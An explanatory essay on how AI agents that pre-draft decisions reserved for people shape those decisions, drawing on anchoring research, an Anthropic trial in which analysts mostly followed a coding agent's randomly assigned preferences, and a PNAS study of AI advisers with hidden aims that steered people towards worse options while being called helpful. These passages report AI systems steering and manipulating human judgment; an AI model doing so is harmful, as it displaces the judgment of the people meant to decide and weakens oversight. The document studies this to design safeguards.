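# Preventing AI assistants from pre-drafting the judgments humans are meant to supply

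## What it means to reserve a decision for a person

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with many steps for someone. It reads files, looks things up, fills in forms and writes messages. Organisations that use agents often keep some steps for people. For example, a doctor confirms the diagnosis, or an editor decides whether to publish a paper. This requirement may come from a law, a company rule, or a line in the agent's instructions that tells it to stop and ask. A *reserved judgment* is a decision that a workflow, rule or law assigns to a person and not to the AI system.

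By the time a reserved decision comes up, the agent has usually done all the work leading to it and could easily write the decision too. *Pre-drafting* means that the system supplies the content of a reserved judgment before the person has formed their own, as a filled-in answer, a recommended option or written reasons. The person still gives the final approval, but it is harder to say whether they are still making the decision. Part of this difficulty predates AI, and psychologists have spent decades studying how seeing someone else's answer first affects a person's judgment.

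Take a furniture shop whose agent handles complaints. A customer writes that a sofa came late and with a scratched leg. The agent reads the email, looks up the delivery record, works out the refund that the shop's terms require and writes a reply. One line on the form belongs to the duty manager: a goodwill payment on top of the refund, at her discretion. When she opens the case, she might find any of these:

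- The amount field already contains £60, and she only has to approve it.
- The field is empty, but above it sit three buttons, and the one for £60 carries the word "recommended".
- There is no figure at all, only a paragraph ready for her signature. It explains that the customer has been patient, has ordered twice before and deserves a generous gesture.
- The screen offers £40, £60 and £80 with no favourite among them. It has no button for paying nothing, or for sending a joiner to mend the leg.

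The shortlist is probably the hardest to notice, because the manager really does choose. The drafted paragraph is nearly as hard to notice, since someone who has just read the case for generosity already has a rough figure in mind. Yocco (2026) argues in *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, a column for interface designers, that the completed field changes the task. Instead of working out the right price, the user judges whether the price on the screen is close enough. The distinction is useful, though Yocco illustrates it with invented prices and reports no experiment of his own.

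### Why keep the decision with a person at all?

One reason is accuracy. The number of days the sofa was late is a matter of fact, and the agent may have misread the record. If the agent and the manager each get such facts wrong one time in ten, independently, both are wrong only one time in a hundred. When only one of them is wrong, they disagree and check the record again. But if the manager sees "11 days late" before she looks, and usually just agrees, the two of them together are wrong almost as often as the agent alone.

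Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, break an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging several estimates shrinks the random error. If two equally good estimates each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. A second opinion therefore halves the variance if the errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) and leaves it unchanged if they are identical ($\rho = 1$).

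Showing someone your answer before asking for theirs raises $\rho$. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, studied people who mention their own tentative answer when they ask for advice. They gain less from averaging the two opinions because their hint introduces shared sources of error. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, point out that advice improves accuracy most when the advisor judges independently, yet people often give up that independence. An agent makes the same mistake when it shows its answer to the person who is supposed to check it.

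The other reason for reserving a decision is that it depends on a person's values or authority rather than on accuracy. Once the facts are known, £20 and £60 are both sensible goodwill payments. Choosing the amount is a *judgment call*, a choice between options that are all defensible. A patient who chooses between two treatments with equal survival rates and different side effects faces one too. A better model would not help, because there is no single correct answer to find. £40 becomes the shop's answer because the person responsible for its customers wants to treat them that way, or because the person with authority over the money chose it.

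Each of the two reasons has a corresponding failure. *Overreliance* is following a machine's advice where it is wrong, and researchers can measure it only where a right answer exists. A manager who accepts a false delivery date overrelies. *Deference* is letting the system's preference settle a choice, whether or not a right answer exists. An agent's *lean* is the option it favours in a judgment call. A manager who pays £60 because the agent leaned towards £60 defers, even though nobody can show that £60 is wrong.

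Deferring to the agent arguably matters even when every option is acceptable. The agent could have chosen an acceptable payment alone, but the shop reserved the choice for a manager so that a person's view of how to treat customers would shape it. If the payments simply follow the agent's leaning, the manager's view has no effect, and a single leaning replaces the judgment of every manager in every branch.

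Executives have always signed letters that their staff drafted, which suggests that a decision reserved for a manager because of her authority can remain hers even when much of it is pre-drafted. She could have refused to sign, and her signature makes her answerable. Pre-drafting is a greater risk when the decision is reserved so that it reflects her values, because a manager who never asks herself what she wants contributes none of them. If she has a settled preference, an agent that knows her past decisions might predict her choice, and pre-drafting may do little harm. But people often find out what they want by having to choose, and then there is no preference yet for the agent to predict.

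Most reserved steps mix the two reasons. The sofa form, for example, puts a matter of fact (the lateness) and a judgment (the payment) on the same screen under one Approve button.

### Anchors, automation and defaults

*Anchoring* is the pull of a first value or answer on a later judgment. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the quantity. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers, even though those numbers had no bearing on the question.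 Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. So asking people to answer before they see the machine's answer can at best replace its anchor with one of their own.

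The two psychologists thought that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues find no evidence for this one-way adjustment. Anchors clearly do influence people's judgments, but designers should be wary of any remedy justified only by the claim that it makes people "adjust further".

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking. It covers both acting on a false output and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Unlike anchoring, which distorts a judgment the person still makes, automation bias means the person skips part of the judging. The manager who never opens the delivery record because the form already has a date on it shows automation bias, even if no number has anchored her judgment.

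A default is whatever happens if the person does nothing, and people tend to leave it alone. Changing a default payment of £60 to £40 takes the manager a few clicks and perhaps an explanation to her own boss, and with fifty complaints in the queue that extra work adds up. She may also read the £60 as a hint about what the company expects her to pay.

Default effects, anchoring and automation bias are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Emptying the amount field removes the default, but if "£60 recommended" still appears beside it, the anchor is as strong as before. Requiring the manager to open the delivery record guards against automation bias about the date, but it doesn't stop a figure she has already seen from influencing the payment.

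### Judges and advisors

To find out how far an answer moves someone, researchers need to control who sees what and when. The standard setting for this is the judge-advisor system, which Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, credits to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. They wanted to study advice separately from ordinary group discussion, where everyone has an equal say. In a judge-advisor system, one person, the judge, makes the final decision and answers for it, and one or more advisors offer opinions that the judge may ignore. Formally, a person who holds a reserved judgment and an agent that makes suggestions have these same roles.

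In the usual procedure for studying advice, the judge gives an opinion, receives the advice and then revises. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, students or members of the public answer questions about quantities, see an anonymous peer's answer, and finish within minutes for a small payment. These studies provide good evidence about estimates, but much weaker evidence about judgment calls or about professionals who use the same advisor all day.

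When the answers are numbers, the *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose the manager writes down £40, sees the agent's £60, and settles on £50. She has moved £10 out of a possible £20, so the weight of advice is 10/20 = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at £40 and 1 if she had adopted £60. Moving away from the advice gives a negative value, and overshooting it gives a value above 1. If her first figure had been £60, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined, which is appropriate because nobody can tell how far advice moved a person who already agreed with it.

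When people choose among named options instead of giving numbers, researchers can't measure the distance between an answer and the advice. They usually count how often the final choice matches the advice instead, as Treffenstädt explains. This measure is less precise, and if nobody asked for a first choice, it counts people who already agreed with the advice as people who took it.

The prefilled field has this problem. When the manager approves £60, the system stores the agent's £60 and her £60. The record is the same whether she would have picked £60 unprompted, had £20 in mind, or hadn't thought about it. *Misjudging our Influence on Others* (Rader, 2015) shows that the opposite error is also possible. If the manager had meant to pay nothing, the agent suggests £60, and she pays £30, she seems to have ignored the advice but has moved halfway towards it, so the weight of advice is again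 0.5.

Rader also tested whether people who give advice notice the gap. They mostly didn't unless a prompt made them think about why the other person's first opinion mattered, and without that prompt they judged their own influence less accurately. Anyone who reads an agent's approval logs is in much the same position, because a 95% approval rate could mean either that the agent predicted its managers' decisions very well or that the managers had stopped looking.

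Randomly assigning some managers to see the prefilled figure and others to see an empty field, then comparing their average estimates, can partly make up for a missing first estimate. The wheel of fortune experiment used the same principle with two different anchors. This method measures the figure's average effect on a group, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular manager made up her own mind in a given case.

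### Does it help to answer first?

A *human-first order* is a design in which the person records an answer before the system shows its own. It is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which uses interface steps, such as a delay or a required first answer, that are meant to make a person think before accepting advice. It produces the missing first estimate as a by-product. It also changes the person's judgment, and experiments on advice from other people give some idea how.

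Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who saw advice before making their own estimate with people who saw it afterward. The tasks included guessing a person's age from a photograph. In one experiment with 605 participants, described in the Association for Psychological Science summary *Some Advice on Advice*, half saw a suggested age before they saw the photograph and half guessed first. The suggested age was the median guess of a separate group, so it was fairly good advice. The people who saw the advice first ended up with fewer estimates close to it than those who guessed first, the opposite of what simple anchoring would predict. They also trusted the advice less and looked harder for other cues. The researchers call this a "push-away" effect.

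Bad advice had a different effect in an experiment with 1,232 participants, where some people received absurdly high or low suggestions, such as that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. Those who saw such a number before guessing moved towards it and became less accurate, while those who had already guessed were less affected. Overall, the group that guessed first was more accurate, though both orders produced better answers than no advice.

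This is encouraging for the human-first order when the person is there as a check, since a check is mainly useful when the advice is badly off. But people who answer first tend to discount the advice they then receive. Rader reports that in numerical tasks people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and that this average includes many who ignore it completely. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people can see the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind anyone else's.

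Forming a view before seeing other people's can make the final judgment substantially less accurate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group made a first estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then revised. The other group saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they could not form a view of their own. This "blindfolded" group had a mean error of 66.0, against 76.2 for the group that knew what the food was, who had kept their first estimate in more than half of the cases. A plain average of the six estimates would have had an error of about 55, lower than either group's.

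In a second study, the researchers stopped asking for first estimates and simply told one group the name of the food. The gap hardly changed (66.1 against 76.0). People seem to form a private answer even when nobody asks for one, and then favour advice close to it. So a prefilled field may leave the manager's own view intact but unrecorded. The blindfolded students were also less confident (48% against 56%), so confidence did not indicate which group had done better.

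The calorie studies don't contradict the photograph experiments, where both groups could see the face and only the order varied. Participants in the calorie studies couldn't see the question, and they received several independent opinions, whereas an agent typically gives one. The studies show that pooling opinions and checking them are different tasks. Someone who doesn't know what the food is can average six estimates very well but can't tell when all six are wrong.

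### Moving towards advice can be sensible

A high weight of advice does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) disputes that label for much of what AI experiments report, and gives the example of a buyer making an offer on a four-bedroom house. Starting from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjusting for the extra room is a good method, because the neighbour's price is information as well as an anchor.

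How far a person should move from their own estimate toward another depends on how good each estimate is. A thesis chapter, *Context of advice*, gives the rule of weighting each estimate by its relative precision, where precision is one divided by the error variance. In the sofa example, the three numbers can now be estimates of the cost of mending the scratched leg, which does have a right answer. The manager thinks £40, the agent estimates £60, and she settles on £50. The example assumes that neither of them is biased and that their errors are unrelated.

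If the manager is typically off by £20 and the agent by £10, the precisions are 1/400 and 1/100, so the agent's advice should get a weight of 0.8 and the best combined estimate is £56. By stopping at £50, she has moved too little. If the agent is instead typically off by £40, its advice should get a weight of only 0.2, the best estimate is £44, and she has moved too far. Her weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, so nobody can call it overreliance or underreliance without knowing how reliable the agent is.

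Even that knowledge would not settle the matter for the goodwill payment, because there is no correct amount. The manager may still have good reasons to move towards the agent's figure. Perhaps the agent chose £60 because the shop paid about that much in similar cases last year, and she cares about treating customers alike. She would then be using relevant information from the suggestion. It would count against her if her payment followed the agent's preference when that preference carried no information. Researchers can test for this by assigning preferences to agents at random, so that agents with the same facts favour different options, and then checking whether people's choices follow those preferences. One randomized trial had data analysts work with a coding agent that had been given a preference.

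## Analysts working with a coding agent that had been given a preference

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the trial in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that an agent writes the code and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Research on overreliance couldn't settle it because judgment calls have no right answer, so the researchers gave each agent a randomly chosen preference and measured how far the experts' choices followed it.

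### The farm advisory task

Fifty people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, did the analysis with an agent. All programmed in Python or R and had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, adds that almost a third had two years' experience or less as analysts.

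Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative. Greenfields subsidises a farm advisory service, which about 40% of its members have chosen to join. The board wants to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and has set a threshold of about a 3% to 4% gain in productivity. Participants had to estimate the gain, give a confidence interval and make a recommendation, which could be a one-year pilot as a compromise.

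Farms that chose to join may have been better run all along, so nobody can simply compare members who joined with members who didn't. On the way to an estimate, the analyst had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options:

- **What to measure.** The board never defined productivity. It could mean crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost.
- **How to compare.** Difference-in-differences compares the change in the enrolled farms with the change in the others over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and corrects for known differences between them.
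- **Which farms to cover.** The estimate can describe the farms that enrolled, or the whole membership.
- **How to weight them.** Every farm can count the same, or farms that produce more can count for more.

Suppose the advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser. Yield per hectare might rise by 6% while yield per pound spent rises by 1%. Only the first figure meets the board's threshold, though both analysts calculated correctly. 新智元 reports that each choice in the trial could move the estimate by several percentage points.

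Some of these questions involve values as well as technique. Whether a small farm's gain should count as much as a large farm's depends on the cooperative's purpose, and arguably the analyst should have asked the board.

Participants spent about an hour in a browser-based code editor with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each participant, separate coin flips set the agent's preference on each of the four decisions and on the final recommendation. In hidden instructions, the researchers told the agent to treat the preference as its own view, bring it up when the analysis reached that decision, and make the best case the data would support. They told it not to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and they allowed it to change its position if the data clearly went against it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

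### From 86% agreement to a gap of 72 points

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent leaned towards 86% of the time. Chance would give 50%. The researchers' main estimate is a different number, which compares the people whose agents leaned towards option A with the people whose agents leaned towards option B:

$$\text{effect of the lean} = P(\text{chose A} \mid \text{agent leaned A}) - P(\text{chose A} \mid \text{agent leaned B})$$

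If 86% of analysts in each group follow the agent, then 86% of the first group choose A. In the second group, 86% choose B and 14% choose A, so the gap between the groups is 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. In general, an agreement rate of $a$ in both groups gives a gap of $2a - 1$.

The gap is the better measure because agreement can arise without any influence. If every analyst picked yield per hectare whatever the agent suggested, and the coin flips happened to give 30 of the 50 agents a lean that way, agreement would be 60% even though the leans changed nothing. The gap would be zero, because everyone in both groups would have chosen the same option.

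If nobody picks an option just to contradict the agent, then 86 matches with the coin in every 100 choices mean that about 72 choices depended on it. The other 28 would have come out the same either way, and the coin would match half of those by luck, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

### The four registered results

The researchers registered their plan for estimating four quantities with a public archive. The p-value beside each quantity is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the lean had no effect.

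| What the agent's lean might change | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken on an analytical decision | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The 95% interval around the 72 points runs from 60 to 83, which corresponds to agreement of roughly 80% to 92%, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. Agreement was highest on what to measure (92%) and how to weight the farms (90%), and lower on the comparison method (82%) and which farms to cover (81%). With fifty people per decision, differences of that size could easily be chance, so they aren't good evidence that analysts defend their statistics more firmly than their values.

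The p-values in the middle two rows of the table are above the usual cut-off of 0.05. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of participants recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. The third row measures whether participants followed the agent's preference even when their own estimates pointed the other way, for example by recommending a rollout after estimating a gain of 1%. An effect of 23 points there would be worrying, but the trial can neither establish it nor rule it out. The evidence on recommendations is much weaker than the evidence on analytical decisions, because the 50 participants made 200 analytical decisions but only 50 recommendations.

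There was also less left to decide by then, because an estimate clearly above or below the board's bar more or less settles the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis outside their registered plan, the researchers used only the four coin flips for the analytical decisions to predict whether each recommendation was to roll out or discontinue, and they were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

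I read this exploratory figure as support for a mechanism that the task already makes plausible, in which the coin flip determines the agent's preference, the preference determines the choice, the choice changes the estimate, and the estimate determines the recommendation.

 

However, the four coin flips had sixteen possible combinations, with about three people in each, so the 82% may partly reflect quirks of this group. The researchers also designed the task so that each choice could push the estimate across the threshold, and many real analyses are less sensitive. Even so, the result matters for anyone who reserves only the final recommendation for a person, because at Greenfields that step left the least to judge.

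### Analysts who had already taken a side

KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Many participants probably had no opinion yet. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts then changed their choice in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. Those percentages would fit 12 of 20 cases and 1 of 18, so the comparison is based on few people, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

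One analyst spent more than forty minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then asked Claude to implement it. Claude wrote the code and argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

This is discouraging for the human-first order, at least when the agent argues back, because a person can write down a view and still give it up minutes later. But the trial didn't assign anyone to answer first. People who volunteer an opinion early may hold it more firmly than most, in which case requiring a first answer would protect others even less. Or recording an answer may itself make people defend it. The 38 cases don't show which explanation is right.

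There was a good argument on each side, and the analyst heard one chosen by coin flip. That makes the analyst's change of mind a problem, even though advice is meant to change minds through good arguments.

### What they remembered, and whose reasons they gave

After the task, participants explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so the problem is not that they forgot what they had done.

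In explaining their reasons, Herdağdelen and colleagues found, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. According to 新智元, that 52% includes the 35% who called it mostly or entirely their own. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), counts the 35% as a separate group, but "more than half", the paper's own phrase, would be an odd description of the resulting 87%.

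Analysts who didn't mention the agent in their reasons may not have been concealing its role. The questionnaire asked why an option was better, and "difference-in-differences deals with fixed differences between farms" properly answers that, whoever thought of it first. But the omission makes the written reasons useless as evidence of independent thought. Estate agents behaved similarly in an older anchoring experiment. According to The Transmitter, a manipulated listing price influenced them as much as it influenced students, yet they largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

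Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they had followed the agent. They rated their confidence in their recommendation from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), a data scientist's response to the trial, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, and it affects any rule that depends on people disclosing their use of AI, because an analyst could fill in a disclosure form honestly and still leave out most of what the agent contributed.

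### Persuaded, or going along?

The researchers leave open whether high agreement means that the agent convinced the analysts or that the analysts didn't think the point was worth arguing.

The repeated arguments are weak evidence of persuasion, because someone who went along out of convenience and then has to give a reason will naturally use the one the agent supplied. The analyst who used five words to give up forty minutes of planning doesn't sound especially convinced. But people who knew they had merely gone along might have reported less confidence, and the analysts didn't.

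*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which frontier models competed against champion debaters and professional canvassers. Over nearly 20,000 conversations about policy, the models moved people's views about 5 points more than the human experts did, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. The farm analysts may have needed less persuading, since most people have some opinion about a policy they vote on, but few arrive at work with a settled opinion on weighting farms by production.

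The distinction matters because a persuaded analyst has at least weighed something. If the board asks why the estimate covers only enrolled farms, that analyst can give an answer and defend it. An analyst who went along has done little more than sign off. But even a persuaded analyst's decision isn't fully their own, since many of the same analysts would apparently have defended the opposite choice just as confidently if the coin had landed the other way.

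The analysts can reasonably be defended because they had no way of knowing that the agent's preference was random. In ordinary use, a model's preference may reflect common practice in thousands of published analyses, which would be a good reason to give it weight. The analysts were therefore not foolish, but this doesn't show that they made the decisions themselves, and they could have asked the agent at any point for the arguments against its preference.

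"Manipulation" seems too strong a word for this result, though Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called it classic subconscious manipulation, 新智元 reports. The agent gave its reasons openly, and only the origin of its preference was hidden. It influenced analysts by, in the researchers' words, "making the case for only one option", and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

### Advisers with a hidden, harmful aim

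Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues studied something closer to manipulation in an experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, consulted an AI adviser and rated them again.

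One adviser was neutral, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics. The two harmful advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold compared with the neutral one. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones.

Most people still called the harmful advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% said this of the harmful adviser that used no special tactics and 78.9% of the one that did, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.5%, 75.6% and 87.2% respectively, so people there barely distinguished the neutral adviser from the harmful one that used no special tactics.

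This experiment measured overreliance because its options had a designed ranking, while the Anthropic trial measured deference. Honest advocacy settled most choices between good options in the Anthropic trial, and dishonest advocacy in this experiment moved many people towards bad options even though they had already recorded their own rating. The figures (38 points and 72) aren't comparable, because one group rated consumer products and personal problems and the other made technical choices in the middle of a long task.

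### How far the Anthropic result extends

Researchers register their analysis plans so that they can't pick whichever analysis looks best after seeing the data. The Anthropic team registered its plan after 17 participants, a third of the eventual sample, had already started. This is a weakness, but it probably doesn't matter much for the main finding, because a convenient choice of analysis could turn a gap of 5 points into one of 15 but could hardly produce one of 72. Two of the four registered results also fell short of significance, which would be surprising if the team had shaped its plan around the data.

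The setting raises more serious doubts. The study used one task and synthetic data, and no farmer stood to lose anything. An analyst who has to defend the estimate to a real board might push back more. Participants knew the statistical methods but not the field, whereas an agronomist or the cooperative's own accountant would probably have had a view on yield per hectare from the start. Still, analysts often work on subjects they don't know well, and that is when an agent's help is most attractive.

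IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. The study had only fifty participants, so a moderate difference between junior and senior analysts could have gone undetected. The finding rules out little beyond the idea that expertise made people immune.

The agent in the trial was also instructed to take sides. An ordinary agent might lay out both options, which would presumably weaken its influence. Or it might pick one and write the code without mentioning that a choice existed. The user would then have no argument to resist, and the influence could be just as strong. The trial measured open advocacy, so it doesn't give the size of either effect.

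### The work was faster and cleaner with an agent

Eleven other recruits chose to do the task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which reports came from which group found serious flaws in method or code in six of their eleven reports (55%) and in three of the fifty (6%) by people who had used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

Chance would rarely produce a gap in quality that wide. But the eleven had chosen to turn down the coding agent, and people who do that may differ from the rest in skill, patience or how they like to work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows how much this kind of self-selection can matter. Social scientists who had chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. When the company gave 400 randomly chosen researchers access, they started 14% more empirical projects over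 six months than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. So far, the randomized comparison shows much less benefit from the agents than the voluntary one, though six months is short for a paper in social science and a difference may yet appear.

Heavy use of an agent can also lower quality. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals to think aloud while completing a data-science hiring assessment from a major US company, all with the same agent. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often resisted this tradeoff by breaking the problem into parts and examining the agent's output, and they finished less as a result.

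This seems to conflict with the Anthropic trial, where expertise offered no reliable protection, probably because experts had to do different things in the two studies. An expert who inspects an invalid solution can find the error. An expert who inspects a competent difference-in-differences analysis has no error to find, so the other defensible option never comes up. Careful review protects against overreliance but may do nothing about deference. The think-aloud study can only suggest this, because it had 20 participants and did not randomly assign expertise.

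If the gain in quality is real, keeping agents away from reserved work would sacrifice that gain to protect the judgment calls. An organisation could instead use the agent for coding and checking, and withhold only its preferences on the few decisions that matter. Nobody in the trial worked that way, so its results can't be used to estimate what would be lost by doing so.

### When many teams use the same model

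The researchers also ran the agent on the task without an assigned lean. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent with no preferences would choose any particular combination about 3% of the time. Without the coin flip, the agent still has a consistent set of leans, which nobody chose for the purpose.

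Suppose a hundred teams study similar advisory services and all use this agent, and that analysts working without it would split evenly between the two measures of productivity. If the rate from the trial carried over, 86 teams would choose the same measure. A reader of the hundred reports would take that as broad agreement among experts, when it would largely be the result of one model's preference. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research, where a team may use a model to help design the tests that the same model has to pass.

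A shared adviser reduces accuracy on matters of fact, and on judgment calls it can hide how much a conclusion depends on the method. When analysts choose differently among defensible methods, readers can see that dependence in the spread of their results. If they all choose alike, the conclusion looks firmer than it is. Some convergence is welcome because results are easier to compare when teams measure the same thing, and a model's default may well be good practice. But a profession would want to adopt such a standard deliberately.

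*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that users can restore variety by telling an agent what they believe. In the study, two coding agents received a question about immigration that many human teams had already analysed, with an anti-immigration view stated in the prompt. Human analysts with such views had produced estimates that shifted in the expected direction. The agents' estimates barely moved; one agent's went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. This is reassuring for anyone worried about biased research, but it also suggests that analysts with very different outlooks could receive nearly the same analysis. The Anthropic agents did change their choices, but their instructions named a specific option for each decision rather than a general belief.

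Models from different companies may have different preferences. *Nobody asked for it* (Schipper, 2026), a software developer's own test, gave 23 models the same three programming tasks and found recognisable habits in each line of models. But many habits were common to most of the models. In 69 of 83 runs through the companies' programming interfaces, the model added a creation-date field that the task hadn't requested. Using several models would probably restore some variety, but among products rather than analysts.

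The concern grows as more analysts use coding agents. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

### What the researchers propose

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin want agents and their users to make decision points visible as they work. An agent that reaches the choice between yield per hectare and yield per cost would stop and mark it as a choice. Analysts would state their assumptions. The agent could then give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering its own.

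Arguing for both options addresses the most obvious fault in the trial, where participants rarely heard the other side. It might not remove the bias entirely, because one argument has to come first and a model that favours an option may write the better case for it even without being told to. Asking for the user's view first would address the 77% of decisions in which the agent gave its view before the analyst did. But in 38 cases the analyst had already taken a side, and most of those who then met disagreement from the agent gave way. The two proposals would probably work better together, with the user answering first and the agent then arguing for both options.

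Turner suggests that analysts set up a standing instruction file that tells the agent to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to say how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. Displaying the results of several alternative analyses side by side serves the same purpose. KIberblick advises writing a short note of one's own leaning before typing the prompt.

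The researchers recommend that organisations decide which choices need a person's own judgment and set aside time for them. A signature on a recommendation has long counted as evidence that someone judged it independently, and their results weaken that evidence. They also call for ways to measure deference and help experts notice it. Giving agents arbitrary preferences is one way to measure it, but a company that did this secretly on live decisions would cause some of the harm it wanted to detect. Practice cases with invented data would avoid that.

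The trial compared agents given opposite preferences, so it tested none of these remedies. Researchers have tested several of them in online experiments, mostly on tasks with right answers, where they could also count mistakes.

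## Online experiments that delay, hide or offer the machine's answer

A designer who wants people to think for themselves can make the system wait until they have answered, delay its answer by half a minute, or show it only when they click a button. Researchers have compared these arrangements online, mostly with members of the public paid small sums to answer questions.

### Judging a defendant before or after the system does

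Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, used invented criminal cases to compare judgments people made before and after seeing the machine's answer. Their interface imitated a risk-rating tool for Catalan prisons, where an official sees the system's rating and clicks to confirm or modify it, and so never has to state a view of their own.

In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain each judged three cases. They read seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, though two were a little ambiguous. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and incorrectly in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment (high, medium or low) with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first and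 then confirmed or modified the rating.

In the case with wrong advice, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the right judgment, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the rating. This gap overstates the case for the human-first order, because the people who judged first had not yet seen any advice on that case, so 66.2% is how well people did alone. After they saw the wrong rating, only 43.2% settled on the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same confirm-or-modify step. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

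Of the 74 people who had judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's wrong rating outright, while 32 gave the right one and 32 chose "medium". Some of those who chose "medium" had probably been unsure from the start, but many seem to have moved to the middle when the AI's rating differed from theirs. An approval log would record them as overruling the AI, even though its mistake had changed their answer.

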